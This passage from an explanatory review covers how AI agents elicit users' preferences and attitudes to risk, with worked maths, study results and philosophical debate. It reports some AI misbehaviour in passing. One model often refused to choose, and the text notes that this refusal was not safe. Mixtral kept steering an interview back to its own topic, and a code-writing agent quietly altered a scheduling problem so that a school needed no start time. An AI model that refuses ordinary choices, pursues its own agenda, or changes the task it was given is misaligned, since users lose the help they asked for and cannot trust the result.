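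P(user chooses a over b) = exp(u(a)/T) / (exp(u(a)/T) + exp(u(b)/T))

T controls how often people choose the option they like less, and GUIDE sets it to 0.5. GUIDE's scoring limits the difference in utility between two options to 1, so even a person with the strongest possible preference has only an 88% chance of choosing the option they prefer. A single surprising answer therefore can't rule out a candidate.

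GUIDE's utility function is simpler than Nair's. It is additive and treats a portfolio's volatility as one more feature the user may dislike. GUIDE doesn't estimate a utility curve for money, so its weights don't give the certainty equivalent of a lottery. An agent choosing a backup would still need the probability and utility of both a leak and a permanent loss.

### One update by hand

Suppose the wedding photographer is choosing between a cloud backup and an encrypted one, and only two dimensions matter. The cloud backup scores 0.9 for protection against loss and 0.2 for privacy, and the encrypted backup scores 0.6 and 0.9. With three candidates instead of 200, all equally likely at first, the calculation looks like this:

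| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on protection against loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on privacy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Utility of the cloud backup | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Utility of the encrypted backup | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Chance of choosing the cloud backup | 60% | 40% | 23% |
| Probability before the answer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probability after she chooses the cloud backup | 48.6% | 32.6% | 18.8% |

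For candidate A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives exp(1.66)/(exp(1.66) + exp(1.26)) = 0.60. Multiplying each candidate's old probability by the chance of the answer under that candidate gives 0.200, 0.134 and 0.077. Dividing each of these by their sum gives the last row.

GUIDE recommends the option with the highest average utility across the candidates. The encrypted backup led by 0.75 to 0.55 before the photographer answered, and it still leads by 0.71 to 0.63 even though she chose the other option. GUIDE treats her choice as weak evidence, which makes sense for a hasty click but would annoy someone who chose deliberately.

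GUIDE applies the same update to free text. If the photographer types "I couldn't face my clients if their addresses got out", a language model gives each dimension a positive or negative score based on what the remark implies about it. GUIDE converts these scores into a capped change in each candidate's probability. Here candidate C would gain and candidate A would lose. GUIDE calculates the change with a fixed formula that isn't based on how often people with given weights make such remarks, so a dramatic writer and a reserved one with the same preferences could end up with different profiles.

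Some remarks, such as "nothing above 40% risk", don't fit a weighted sum, so GUIDE stores them as rules. A hard rule removes every option that breaks it, like a hard limit in a risk profile, while a soft rule lowers the probability of candidates whose weights conflict with it.

### Choosing the next question

GUIDE chooses questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average. It measures uncertainty about how the user would rank the options, using entropy:

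H = −Σ P(ranking) × log₂ P(ranking)

Entropy is 0 when the ranking is certain and 1 bit when two rankings are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H now − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer

In the example, candidate A ranks the cloud backup first and the other two rank the encrypted backup first, so the entropy starts at 0.918 bits. Asking the photographer to choose between the backups has an expected gain of 0.053 bits. GUIDE could instead ask whether she cares more about never losing her pictures or about keeping strangers from seeing them. If each candidate answers "privacy" with a probability equal to its weight on privacy, this question has an expected gain of 0.256 bits, so GUIDE would ask it first.

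Information gain differs from value of information, which depends on whether an answer could improve the decision. GUIDE recommends the encrypted backup whichever one the photographer chooses in the first question, so that question's value of information is zero. If she answers the second question by saying that loss matters more, the cloud backup moves just ahead, 0.70 to 0.69.

A rule that looks only one question ahead can also go wrong. If the photographer chose the cloud backup in two such comparisons, the recommendation would change, but neither answer alone could change it. An agent that asked only questions with immediate value would therefore never ask the first one. Boutilier made this argument for planning ahead. GUIDE avoids this problem because it selects questions for the information they provide rather than their immediate value, and it can also plan two comparisons ahead. But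 it may keep asking questions to settle a ranking when the best option is already clear.

### Results with simulated investors

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, such as an aggressive young one and a conservative retiree, each with a hidden set of weights. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 played the investors and answered questions without revealing the weights. Every method chose from the same 75 portfolios and asked 15 questions, and the researchers ran 50 simulations for each investor.

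The table gives the average regret over all five investors, where regret is the difference in utility between the investor's best portfolio and the recommended one. "GUIDE, comparisons only" is the full system, except that it asks only comparison questions once it has found the relevant dimensions. The basic version also leaves out the population data and the search for new dimensions.

| Questions asked | OPEN | PEBOL | Basic GUIDE | GUIDE, comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
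|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

After five questions, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% below that of OPEN and PEBOL. By the fifteenth question it had more than doubled, leaving the full system slightly worse than the basic one. Tiwari and colleagues think that a kind of question GUIDE hasn't used recently can look informative but disturb weights that already fit well. In normal use, GUIDE stops when its ranking settles, which should avoid some of this. The version limited to comparisons was almost as good early on and much steadier later, so the extra kinds of question added little in this test.

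Tiwari and colleagues credit the low starting regret to both the population data and the search, in which a language model proposes new dimensions from what the investor has said. Most of the improvement appeared when they added the search. Adding the population data alone left regret after the first question at 0.444, against 0.442 without it. They didn't test the search without the population data, so the data may still help when combined with the search.

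Tiwari and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 alone, with each model conducting the whole interview and making the recommendation. GUIDE's lead over these models was much smaller than its lead over OPEN and PEBOL. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and did about as well for the other three. The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL may overstate GUIDE's advantage, because those systems used GPT-5.4 mini for their language steps while GUIDE used the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

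### What simulated investors can't test

The invented investors suited GUIDE unusually well. Their hidden utilities were weighted sums of portfolio features, close to the form GUIDE assumes. They had definite preferences before the first question, and they never got tired or changed their minds.

People can give conflicting answers to different kinds of questions, as in preference reversals, but GUIDE adds up evidence from comparisons, direct questions about priorities, rules and free text as if all four measured the same weights. Tests on a simulated investor with one set of weights can't show how large this problem is, and Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

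Li and colleagues tested whether simulated participants can stand in for real ones. Methods that worked better on simulated people generally also worked better on real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the stolen bread. Asking how bad a leak of clients' secrets would be is probably more like asking about the stolen bread than about email addresses, so GUIDE's results are weakest as evidence for the kind of question that matters most to the counsellor.

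### Preferences as portable rules

An agent shouldn't have to interview the same user again for every task. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that stores a user's preferences as a short list of rules in plain language. CLIPR looks at examples of upcoming tasks, asks about the preferences that would decide them, and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and propose a revision, which it accepts only if accuracy on the decisions since the last check doesn't fall.

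In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 84.0% of familiar kitchen tasks, compared with 69.5% for GATE, which works from the raw transcript. On less familiar tasks, including some unrelated to kitchens, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both methods therefore carried preferences over to new tasks. The rules one language model wrote for CLIPR often worked for another, so a user could probably change models without repeating the interview.

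CLIPR shows that qualitative language can be enough when the agent picks from a short list and the user soon says whether it picked correctly. An agent that secures data rarely gets such feedback. The photographer may not find out for years that she would have preferred the other backup. A rule like "prefer healthier snacks" also leaves out how much taste the user would give up for health, just as "prefer private storage" leaves out how much extra risk of losing data the user would accept to make a leak less likely.

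The rules can even omit numbers the user supplied. In one published excerpt, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote "after lunch". The rule also applied the participant's answer about drinks with a meal, "Cold, always", to all drinks.

### Vague and precise speakers

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) measures how much vague language worsens outcomes. The experiment used a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, where ten schools each had to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, giving 59,049 possible schedules. GPT-4.1 played 436 parents, principals and other decision-makers. Each had a utility function that depended on when one particular school started, how many students started at the same time, and how much start times changed across the district.

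Half of these simulated people made vague remarks such as "mornings are hard for families". The other half gave targets, such as a maximum number of students starting at the same time. A second language model used optimisation software to propose schedules. The table shows how often this model found a schedule with the highest possible utility.

| | Vague speakers | Precise speakers |
|---|---|---|
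| One message and one reply | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| The same, after instructions to share everything relevant | 19.3% | 33.5% |
| Full conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% |

Precise language helped, but the chance to react to proposals helped much more. The kind of reaction also mattered. When simulated people could tell only whether a schedule was the best possible for them, conversations succeeded for 44.0% of vague speakers and 70.6% of precise ones. When they could also tell which of their goals it met, the figures were 69.7% and 76.1%. Users who can't state a target may therefore do almost as well as those who can, if they can say what is wrong with a particular proposal.

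These simulated people had an advantage over real ones, because a program calculated the exact utility of every schedule for them and told them when they had found the best one. Drossman and colleagues also scored the best schedule that came up at any point in the conversation. A real parent could easily overlook a good schedule or settle for a worse one. The photographer would find it even harder, because she can't judge by feel whether a 1.5% chance of losing her pictures suits her, the way she can imagine a morning from a school timetable.

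### Do the questions change the preferences?

The first objection to all these interviews is that people may construct a preference while answering, as Slovic pointed out. Chajewska and colleagues tried to find a utility function that the patient already had, and Boutilier explicitly assumes that the user's utilities never change during the interview. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume stable preferences. If a question changes the user's mind, these methods will combine answers from before and after the change as if they described the same preferences.

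Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews shifted participants' opinions. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph on their own. The shares were close, which suggests that the interviews didn't push people in one general direction. Individuals could still have changed their minds without affecting the shares, because someone who became stricter about stealing bread would cancel out someone who became more lenient. The interviews were also short, and nobody had a reason to steer the participants.

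Participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially about stolen bread and email addresses. If a user's answer changes during an interview, the change may therefore be an improvement. If the photographer had never considered that her clients' addresses were on the laptop, a question about them would make her preference better informed. The same question would be manipulative if the agent described how harmful a leak would be without mentioning the lost pictures.

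The simulated people in Drossman and colleagues' study had complete utility functions in their instructions from the start, so the conversations could only bring out preferences that already existed, although the researchers say the conversations let people discover preferences. To test whether an interview changes preferences, researchers would have to interview real people, vary the order and wording of the questions, and see whether the same person ended up with different weights. An agent can run a small version of this test by repeating an early question in different words at the end. If the answers conflict, it can widen its range for the weight.

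### Whose assumptions fill the gaps?

The second objection is that a language model may supply the preferences the user leaves out. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that a chatbot asking open-ended questions ignored much of the input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Li and colleagues found an extreme case with Mixtral, an open-weight model. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, the model asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked how running might help people prepare for emergencies.

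OPEN and GUIDE reduce this problem by keeping the probabilities outside the language model and choosing questions by a formula. GUIDE also uses written rules about groups of investors, which a developer can inspect, edit or delete before any interview. But these rules are assumptions about the user too. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a rule that people over 55 plan for a shorter period than average, which might hold for 80% of them. The other 20% would start with a prior that favors too short a period and need extra answers to correct it.

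Mistakes in such assumptions can be hard to notice. In GUIDE's published description, a higher weight on the "risk tolerance" dimension favours lower-risk portfolios, but the dimension is also positively linked to investors' stated willingness to take risks. Taken literally, this means GUIDE's prior for a bold investor favours safe portfolios. This may be only a slip in the description, but a reader can find it because GUIDE's assumptions are written down, whereas nobody could find the same mistake by reading a language model's weights.

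A missing dimension is the more serious problem. If GUIDE has no dimension for the effort of remembering a password, the photographer's answers about loss or privacy won't show how much she minds that effort. GUIDE can add a dimension when she mentions something new, but this depends on a language model proposing it, and she may never mention passwords.

Users also can't catch errors in a model they never see. In Drossman and colleagues' study, an agent that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent changed the program so that one school no longer needed a time. Another agent couldn't make that mistake because it could change the schedule only through four fixed operations, such as forbidding a time for a school. It found the best schedule in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the agent that wrote code.

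Fixed operations can keep a calculation valid, but they can't show whether it reflects what the user wants. Showing the photographer a list of weights won't settle that either if she judges her own priorities as poorly as Handa and colleagues' participants did. The agent could instead show her a few specific choices that the weights imply, including one that depends on an assumption it made. She may not know whether her weight on privacy should be 0.5 or 0.7, but she can object to a proposed backup that needs a password she knows she will forget.

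## Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk

An agent can learn from an interview how cautious its user is, but the agent's developer still has to decide whether the agent should be equally cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is a set of three reports on this question. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán published them in October 2024 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI.

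They compare two models. A proxy agent acts for its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or limits the tool's attitude to risk, and users choose among several such tools as they might choose among ready-made investment portfolios. A developer can also combine the two, for example by having an agent copy its user's attitude unless that attitude is reckless.

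Whether an agent should copy its user's caution depends partly on whether that caution is a mistake. If people turn down good gambles only because they reason badly, an agent might serve them better by ignoring their caution.

### Caution without a curved utility function

Instead of representing caution by the bend of a utility curve, the philosopher Lara Buchak treats it as a separate ingredient. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a person has utilities, probabilities and a risk function r, which determines how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives a formula that reduces to this for two outcomes:

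REU = u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst))

Here p is the probability of the best outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious and values a coin flip between utilities of 100 and 0 at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, although its expected utility is 50.

Someone with a square-root utility curve who owned nothing else would also value a coin flip for £100 or nothing at £25, but their reason would be that the second £50 is worth less to them than the first. Buchak's person can value every pound equally and still give more weight to the bad outcome. If both had £10,000 in savings, the person with the square-root curve would value the coin flip at £49.94, while Buchak's person would still value it at £25.

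Her theory also allows a pattern of choices that no utility curve can produce, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The table shows a version with smaller prizes, for a person who values every pound equally and has r(p) = p².

| Option | Average payoff | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 for certain | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| 10% £2,000, 89% £1,000, 1% nothing | £1,090 | £990.10 |
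| 11% £1,000, otherwise nothing | £110 | £12.10 |
| 10% £2,000, otherwise nothing | £200 | £20 |

When an option has three possible outcomes, each improvement over the next-worst outcome is multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The second option is therefore worth 0.99² × £1,000 + 0.10² × £1,000 = £990.10.

This person prefers the certain £1,000 to the second option, but prefers the fourth option to the third. Most people make the same pair of choices in Allais's version. These choices violate expected utility theory because both pairs offer the same swap, an 11% chance of £1,000 for a 10% chance of £2,000, and the outcome in the other 89% of cases doesn't change. Buchak's theory allows them because the value of a chance depends on the rest of the gamble. In the first pair, swapping means giving up a certain £1,000, while in the second the person will probably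 get nothing either way.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that Buchak's cautious person is bad at estimating what gambles are worth. Suppose she values a £100 bet on heads and a £100 bet on tails at £25 each. One will pay £100 and the other nothing, so her squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. Someone who values each bet at £50 has a total of 5,000 however the coin lands. Buchak replies that this is a criticism of the person's estimates and doesn't show that she will choose an option that is worse however the coin lands. The criticism also depends on squaring the errors, because each person's unsquared errors add up to £100.

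### Sequences of trades that always lose

A more practical objection is that a trader could exploit such a person. Briggs (2015) explains how in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name.

Suppose the person in the table starts with the second option. She will pay £5 to swap it for a certain £1,000, since £995 is more than £990.10. The trader then tells her whether the 89% event has happened. If it has, both options pay £1,000 and she has wasted £5. If it hasn't, the gamble she gave up now has a 10/11 chance of paying £2,000, which she values at (10/11)² × £2,000 = £1,653, so she pays another £5 to swap back. Either way, she ends up with less money than if she had refused to trade.

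Buchak replies that this works only against a naive chooser, who takes whichever step looks best at the time. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would swap back, so she refuses the first trade. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, and no trader can exploit her in this way.

Sophisticated choice has its own drawback, because such a person will pay up to £9.90 to avoid hearing the trader's news before choosing between the two options. She would do better to hear it for free and take the £1,000 anyway. Buchak answers that someone who knows she won't keep to that plan can't really choose it. Many people are like this, but a developer might be able to build an agent that keeps to its plans. Such an agent would sometimes have to refuse a swap that its user had come to want, and asking the user about a single lottery can't show whether they would accept that refusal.

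In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that if people judge long courses of action as a whole, Buchak's theory gives roughly the same advice as expected utility theory. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² and a linear utility function would value one flip at −$312.50 and refuse it. The same person would value a package of 100 flips at about $7,600, and the package has only a 7% chance of losing money. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions for someone could therefore serve them badly by copying the caution they show in each one.

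### What an agent owes the person it acts for

People such as doctors and financial advisers have long made risky choices for others. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, distinguishes three views of what they owe the other person: they may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, they must apply one particular attitude, or they must defer to the other person's attitude.

In her example, one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The patient loses fewer years on average with the second (1.8), but a cautious patient could reasonably prefer the first. With r(p) = p², the second is as bad as a sure loss of 3.4 years. Suppose the doctor chooses the second treatment anyway and the patient loses nothing.

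Whether the doctor has failed this patient depends on why the patient is cautious. If caution is only a strategy for getting more years of life, the patient has everything they wanted. If they also mind being exposed to the risk, the doctor has imposed something they dislike, even if the outcome was good. Thoma concludes that the usual arguments for respecting people's values extend to their risk attitudes when they mind the risk itself, but that it is unclear whether the arguments do so when caution is only a strategy. Buchak regards risk attitudes as strategies, so a developer can accept her theory without accepting the proxy model.

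*Defending deference* (2023) argues that doctors should defer to the risk attitudes that patients endorse on reflection, both to respect their autonomy and to benefit them. Deferring to those attitudes is different from copying behaviour. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* uses brokerage records and experiments to compare people's plans with what they did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but they cashed in gains early and chased losses. An agent that imitated their trades would chase losses too. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan in advance, so an agent that kept to their plans would be giving them something they seem to want.

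An agent often won't know its user's attitude to risk. Buchak's rule for such cases is to assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a driver finds that the seatbelts in the back of the car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them without seatbelts, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late. More recently, Buchak has compared a person's possible futures to different people with claims on the decision-maker, so that the worst-off future deserves special concern. Thoma points out that this argument, if sound, would seem to justify caution even when deciding for someone known to be bold.

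Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people, by depriving them of gains. They reproduce a comparison of model portfolios by the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to $389,519 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one. These figures don't determine which portfolio an agent should choose for a stranger, but a rule based only on losses would ignore the difference in gains.

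### Who answers for the harm

The strongest reasons for limiting what an agent copies from its user concern other people. Few would want a self-driving car to imitate an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. A car that copied an owner's caution about being late might also speed, to minimise the chance of arriving late.

Developers have a duty to take reasonable care that their products don't cause foreseeable harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a developer who knows about a serious risk and does too little about it is reckless, and one who should have found it by testing is negligent. Off-the-shelf tools are easier to test than proxies calibrated to one person. The developer of a travel agent with three fixed settings could publish how often users of each setting miss flights and how long they wait at airports, but there is no comparable record for a proxy calibrated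 to one person.

Copying the user's attitude to risk may shift some responsibility from the developer to the user, but the reports warn developers against using this to escape blame. They describe a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that an automatic braking system the company had disabled would probably have prevented the crash. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An agent that asked for approval at the last moment would likewise leave its user with most of the blame and little control.

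### Matching the learning method to the evidence

A developer who still wants the agent to act as a proxy has to find out which attitude to risk it should copy. The reports describe three ways of training or instructing an agent and the evidence each one needs.

| Method | Evidence about risk attitude | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, which copies behaviour or infers the goals behind it | What users have actually done | Records may omit the options users rejected and their reasons |
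| Prompting, which gives a language model instructions in words | What users say about themselves | Users may not know their own attitude, and models can apply an instruction too widely |
| Preference modelling, which learns a reward function from ratings or choices | Choices between lotteries | Answers change with the method, the stakes and the wording |

The reports recommend against the third kind of evidence because experiments on risk attitudes have exposed inconsistencies. Better evidence, such as a person's general description of themselves, is coarse, so a model used to estimate a precise risk coefficient from it would mostly be fitting noise.

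Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with five ready-made classes. The user rates their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the agent assigns them to a class. Someone who answers 0 or 1 gets an agent that plans to arrive six hours before an international flight. An answer of 4 to 6 means three hours, and 9 or 10 means one. The agent can then make small adjustments based on feedback.

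They predict that such classes may work better than calibration by learning alone, but they don't report an experiment comparing the two. Their argument is strongest against a model that treats a few noisy answers as exact. Five classes are simpler to explain and test, but a finer model can also protect against noise by starting from a population average and moving away from it only as evidence builds up, which is roughly how the portfolio system GUIDE treats a new investor.

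### Bold with travel, careful with savings

Suppose a user likes to reach the airport two hours before a flight but wants their savings in a conservative portfolio. When asked about risk in general, they answer 5, which puts them in the middle risk class. The agent therefore gets them to the airport three hours early and puts their savings in a moderate portfolio.

The first mistake wastes an hour of their time per flight. The second could be much worse, because the maximum loss in Schwab's comparison was 32.3% for the moderate portfolio and 14.0% for the conservative one, or £16,150 and £7,000 on savings of £50,000.

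Such people are probably common. In the German household survey that tested the general question, answers about different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, so a person's attitude in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between people in another. A single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in all the answers, which makes the general question a sensible starting point, but it leaves a lot out.

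Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend methods designed for each area, and say that what an agent learns about someone's investments shouldn't affect how it handles their health. Separate 0-to-10 questions about travel and savings would have put this user in the right class for each. That supports using coarse classes, but not assigning a single class to the whole person.

A class also leaves out the user's utilities. The wedding photographer and the counsellor could both rate themselves 2 out of 10, but she would most mind losing her files, while he would most mind a leak. The agent can't work out which backup to choose for either of them just from being told that both are cautious.

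### The precedent in finance

Financial firms already sort people into risk classes. In the United States, employers' 401(k) retirement plans typically offer a short menu of investments. Plan operators must show one-, five- and ten-year returns for funds without a fixed return, next to a market benchmark, in a format that makes the options easy to compare. Clatterbuck and colleagues take this as a model for off-the-shelf agents.

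The EU's suitability rules go further, because they make the firm responsible for matching the investment to the client. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). A firm that can't get this information must not make a recommendation.

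The directive sets no formula for turning the answers into a risk class. Firms commonly give points for each answer and convert the total into a label such as cautious, balanced or adventurous. The total can be badly misleading if a taste for risk offsets an inability to afford losses. For example, someone who enjoys gambling but needs the money for next year's rent could wrongly be labelled "balanced". A firm can avoid this by scoring willingness and ability separately and using the lower score. The 0-to-10 question in the Rethink Priorities proposal measures only willingness, so an agent that used it would also have to find out how much the user could afford to lose.

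The evidence that such questions predict how people invest is mixed. Answers to the German survey's general question help to predict who owns shares, but the relationship is too weak to reveal much about one client. The brokerage records in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* also suggest that clients may describe their plans accurately and then abandon them after a loss, which is when a risk class matters most. This matters less when a firm or an agent controls the portfolio, since the client's considered plan may be a better guide than their behaviour in a falling market.

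### Standards in place of preferences

Under the proxy model, an agent should aim to satisfy its user's preferences, and even with an off-the-shelf tool, those preferences usually determine which setting to use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems.

One of their reasons is that people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, and a single utility number doesn't show either. Some of those values may not be comparable with each other. Preferences also change over time and between situations, so a general assistant has no stable set to match. Observing behaviour doesn't solve this because, without assumptions about the mistakes people make, the same behaviour fits both someone who pursues their preferences and someone who systematically acts against them.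 Many systems assume that mistakes are random, but loss aversion and overreaction to small probabilities bias choices in particular directions.

Expected utility theory also accepts any consistent preferences, including cruel ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. If the counsellor didn't care about leaks, an agent that matched his preferences would leave his clients' notes exposed, but a reasonable standard for handling therapy notes would prevent this.

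A defender of preferences can reply that standards leave many decisions open. Any sensible standard for backups would require files to be both private and recoverable, but it wouldn't specify how much extra risk of losing her pictures the photographer should accept to make a leak less likely. Even if she finds the two harms impossible to compare, the agent has to set up some backup or none, and each option trades one harm against the other. The developer's preferences will decide the matter if hers don't. The people who negotiate a standard will also disagree, and they will need a way to weigh what each of them wants.

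The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agent can learn a reward function where people are willing to trade off their values. For the photographer, choosing between two backups is probably such a task. For the counsellor, a professional standard could rule out any backup that stores notes unencrypted, and his own preferences could determine how much time and money to spend on making sure he never loses the key.

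## Whether a language model keeps to a risk profile it is given

A developer who has decided how cautious an agent should be still has to make it behave that way. The easiest method is to write something like "be cautious" into the agent's instructions. How well this works depends on how the underlying language model treats risk by default and how much the instruction changes that.

### Attitudes to risk when nobody assigns one

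Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent for it was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1's 9.29 and GPT-5.6's 9.49. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect risk neutrality.

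They think newer models are more consistent and more risk-neutral because these models more often just calculate the average payoff. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models tended to pick the option with the higher average payoff, while the choices of conversational models depended more on how the options were presented.

A risk-neutral default is a poor fit for some users. The cautious wedding photographer with £12,000 in savings needed the cloud backup, but a risk-neutral agent would have set up the encrypted backup. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to treat every scenario as a set of numbers, even those that included legal constraints.

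Two of Anthropic's models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its attitude to risk varied more between kinds of decision. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt or in separate ones, while three other leading models showed no shift. (One passage calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but lower figures mean more stability, so by these figures it was the least stable.) Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and very often refused to choose. Refusing isn't a safe default, since leaving everything as it was gave the photographer the highest expected loss of her three options. All these bets had even odds, so they don't show how the models would treat a 1% chance of disaster.

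Results were different for investment choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree differed between AI companies. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk in one number. In a common version of this calculation, that number is λ, and an asset's score is its expected return minus λ/2 times the square of its standard deviation. An asset with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% then scores higher than one with 5% and 10% only if λ is below about 4.7.

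The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't work anything out first. This may be why they looked more cautious than the newest models did in the token gambles. Their order of preference was fairly stable, but adding a third asset that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that takes more risks in one kind of task also does so in others. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through hidden winds, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. They also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, so the researchers could distinguish a model that misjudged the danger from one that accepted more of it.

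Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the other two was only 0.33, which could easily be chance. How sharply a model reacted to rising danger in one task didn't predict how sharply it reacted in the others. The models also had a much narrower range of attitudes to risk than the people did, so a very cautious or very bold user is unlikely to find a model that suits them without adjustment.

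### Fitting a utility function to a model

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on both default and assigned attitudes to risk. It used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs of lotteries. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a lottery that pays $500 with a 60% chance and $200 otherwise, and one that pays $1,000 with a 30% chance and $50 otherwise. In half of the pairs, both lotteries had the same average payoff, so only the attitude to risk could justify a preference. In the other half, the averages differed, so a model might have to accept a lower average payoff to take less risk.

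They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. To allow for noise, they applied the same Bradley-Terry formula as the portfolio system GUIDE to each lottery's expected utility. They tried ten kinds of utility function and checked how well each predicted choices they hadn't used to fit it. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Model | Type | Choices predicted by the best function |
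|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Trained for mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60.1% |

Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned ones have also learned to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models behaved most as if they had a utility function. At 60%, the DeepSeek model's curve would be of very little use to a developer trying to predict the model's next choice.

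The 93.9% comes from Epstein-Zin utility, a function economists designed for decisions over time. No other function predicted more than about 56% of that model's choices. But for a single lottery, the fitted function ranks options in the same order as the one-parameter curve used for the Holt and Laury list, with r = 3.5. The simpler curve probably failed because, with prizes in the hundreds of dollars, a curve that bends so sharply produces utility differences so small that the fitting procedure would treat the model's choices as coin flips.

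At r = 3.5, a 50-50 chance of $500 or $200 is worth a sure $253, although it pays $350 on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fitted r was 0.56, which makes the same lottery worth $331. By their lottery choices, then, Llama is much the more cautious of the two. But on a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Llama scored 25.6 and Qwen 22.7, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. The questionnaire reverses the order. (Six of the seven accuracy figures published for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are identical to the base version's, which suggests a copying error, so its r is less certain.)

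### What the word "cautious" changes

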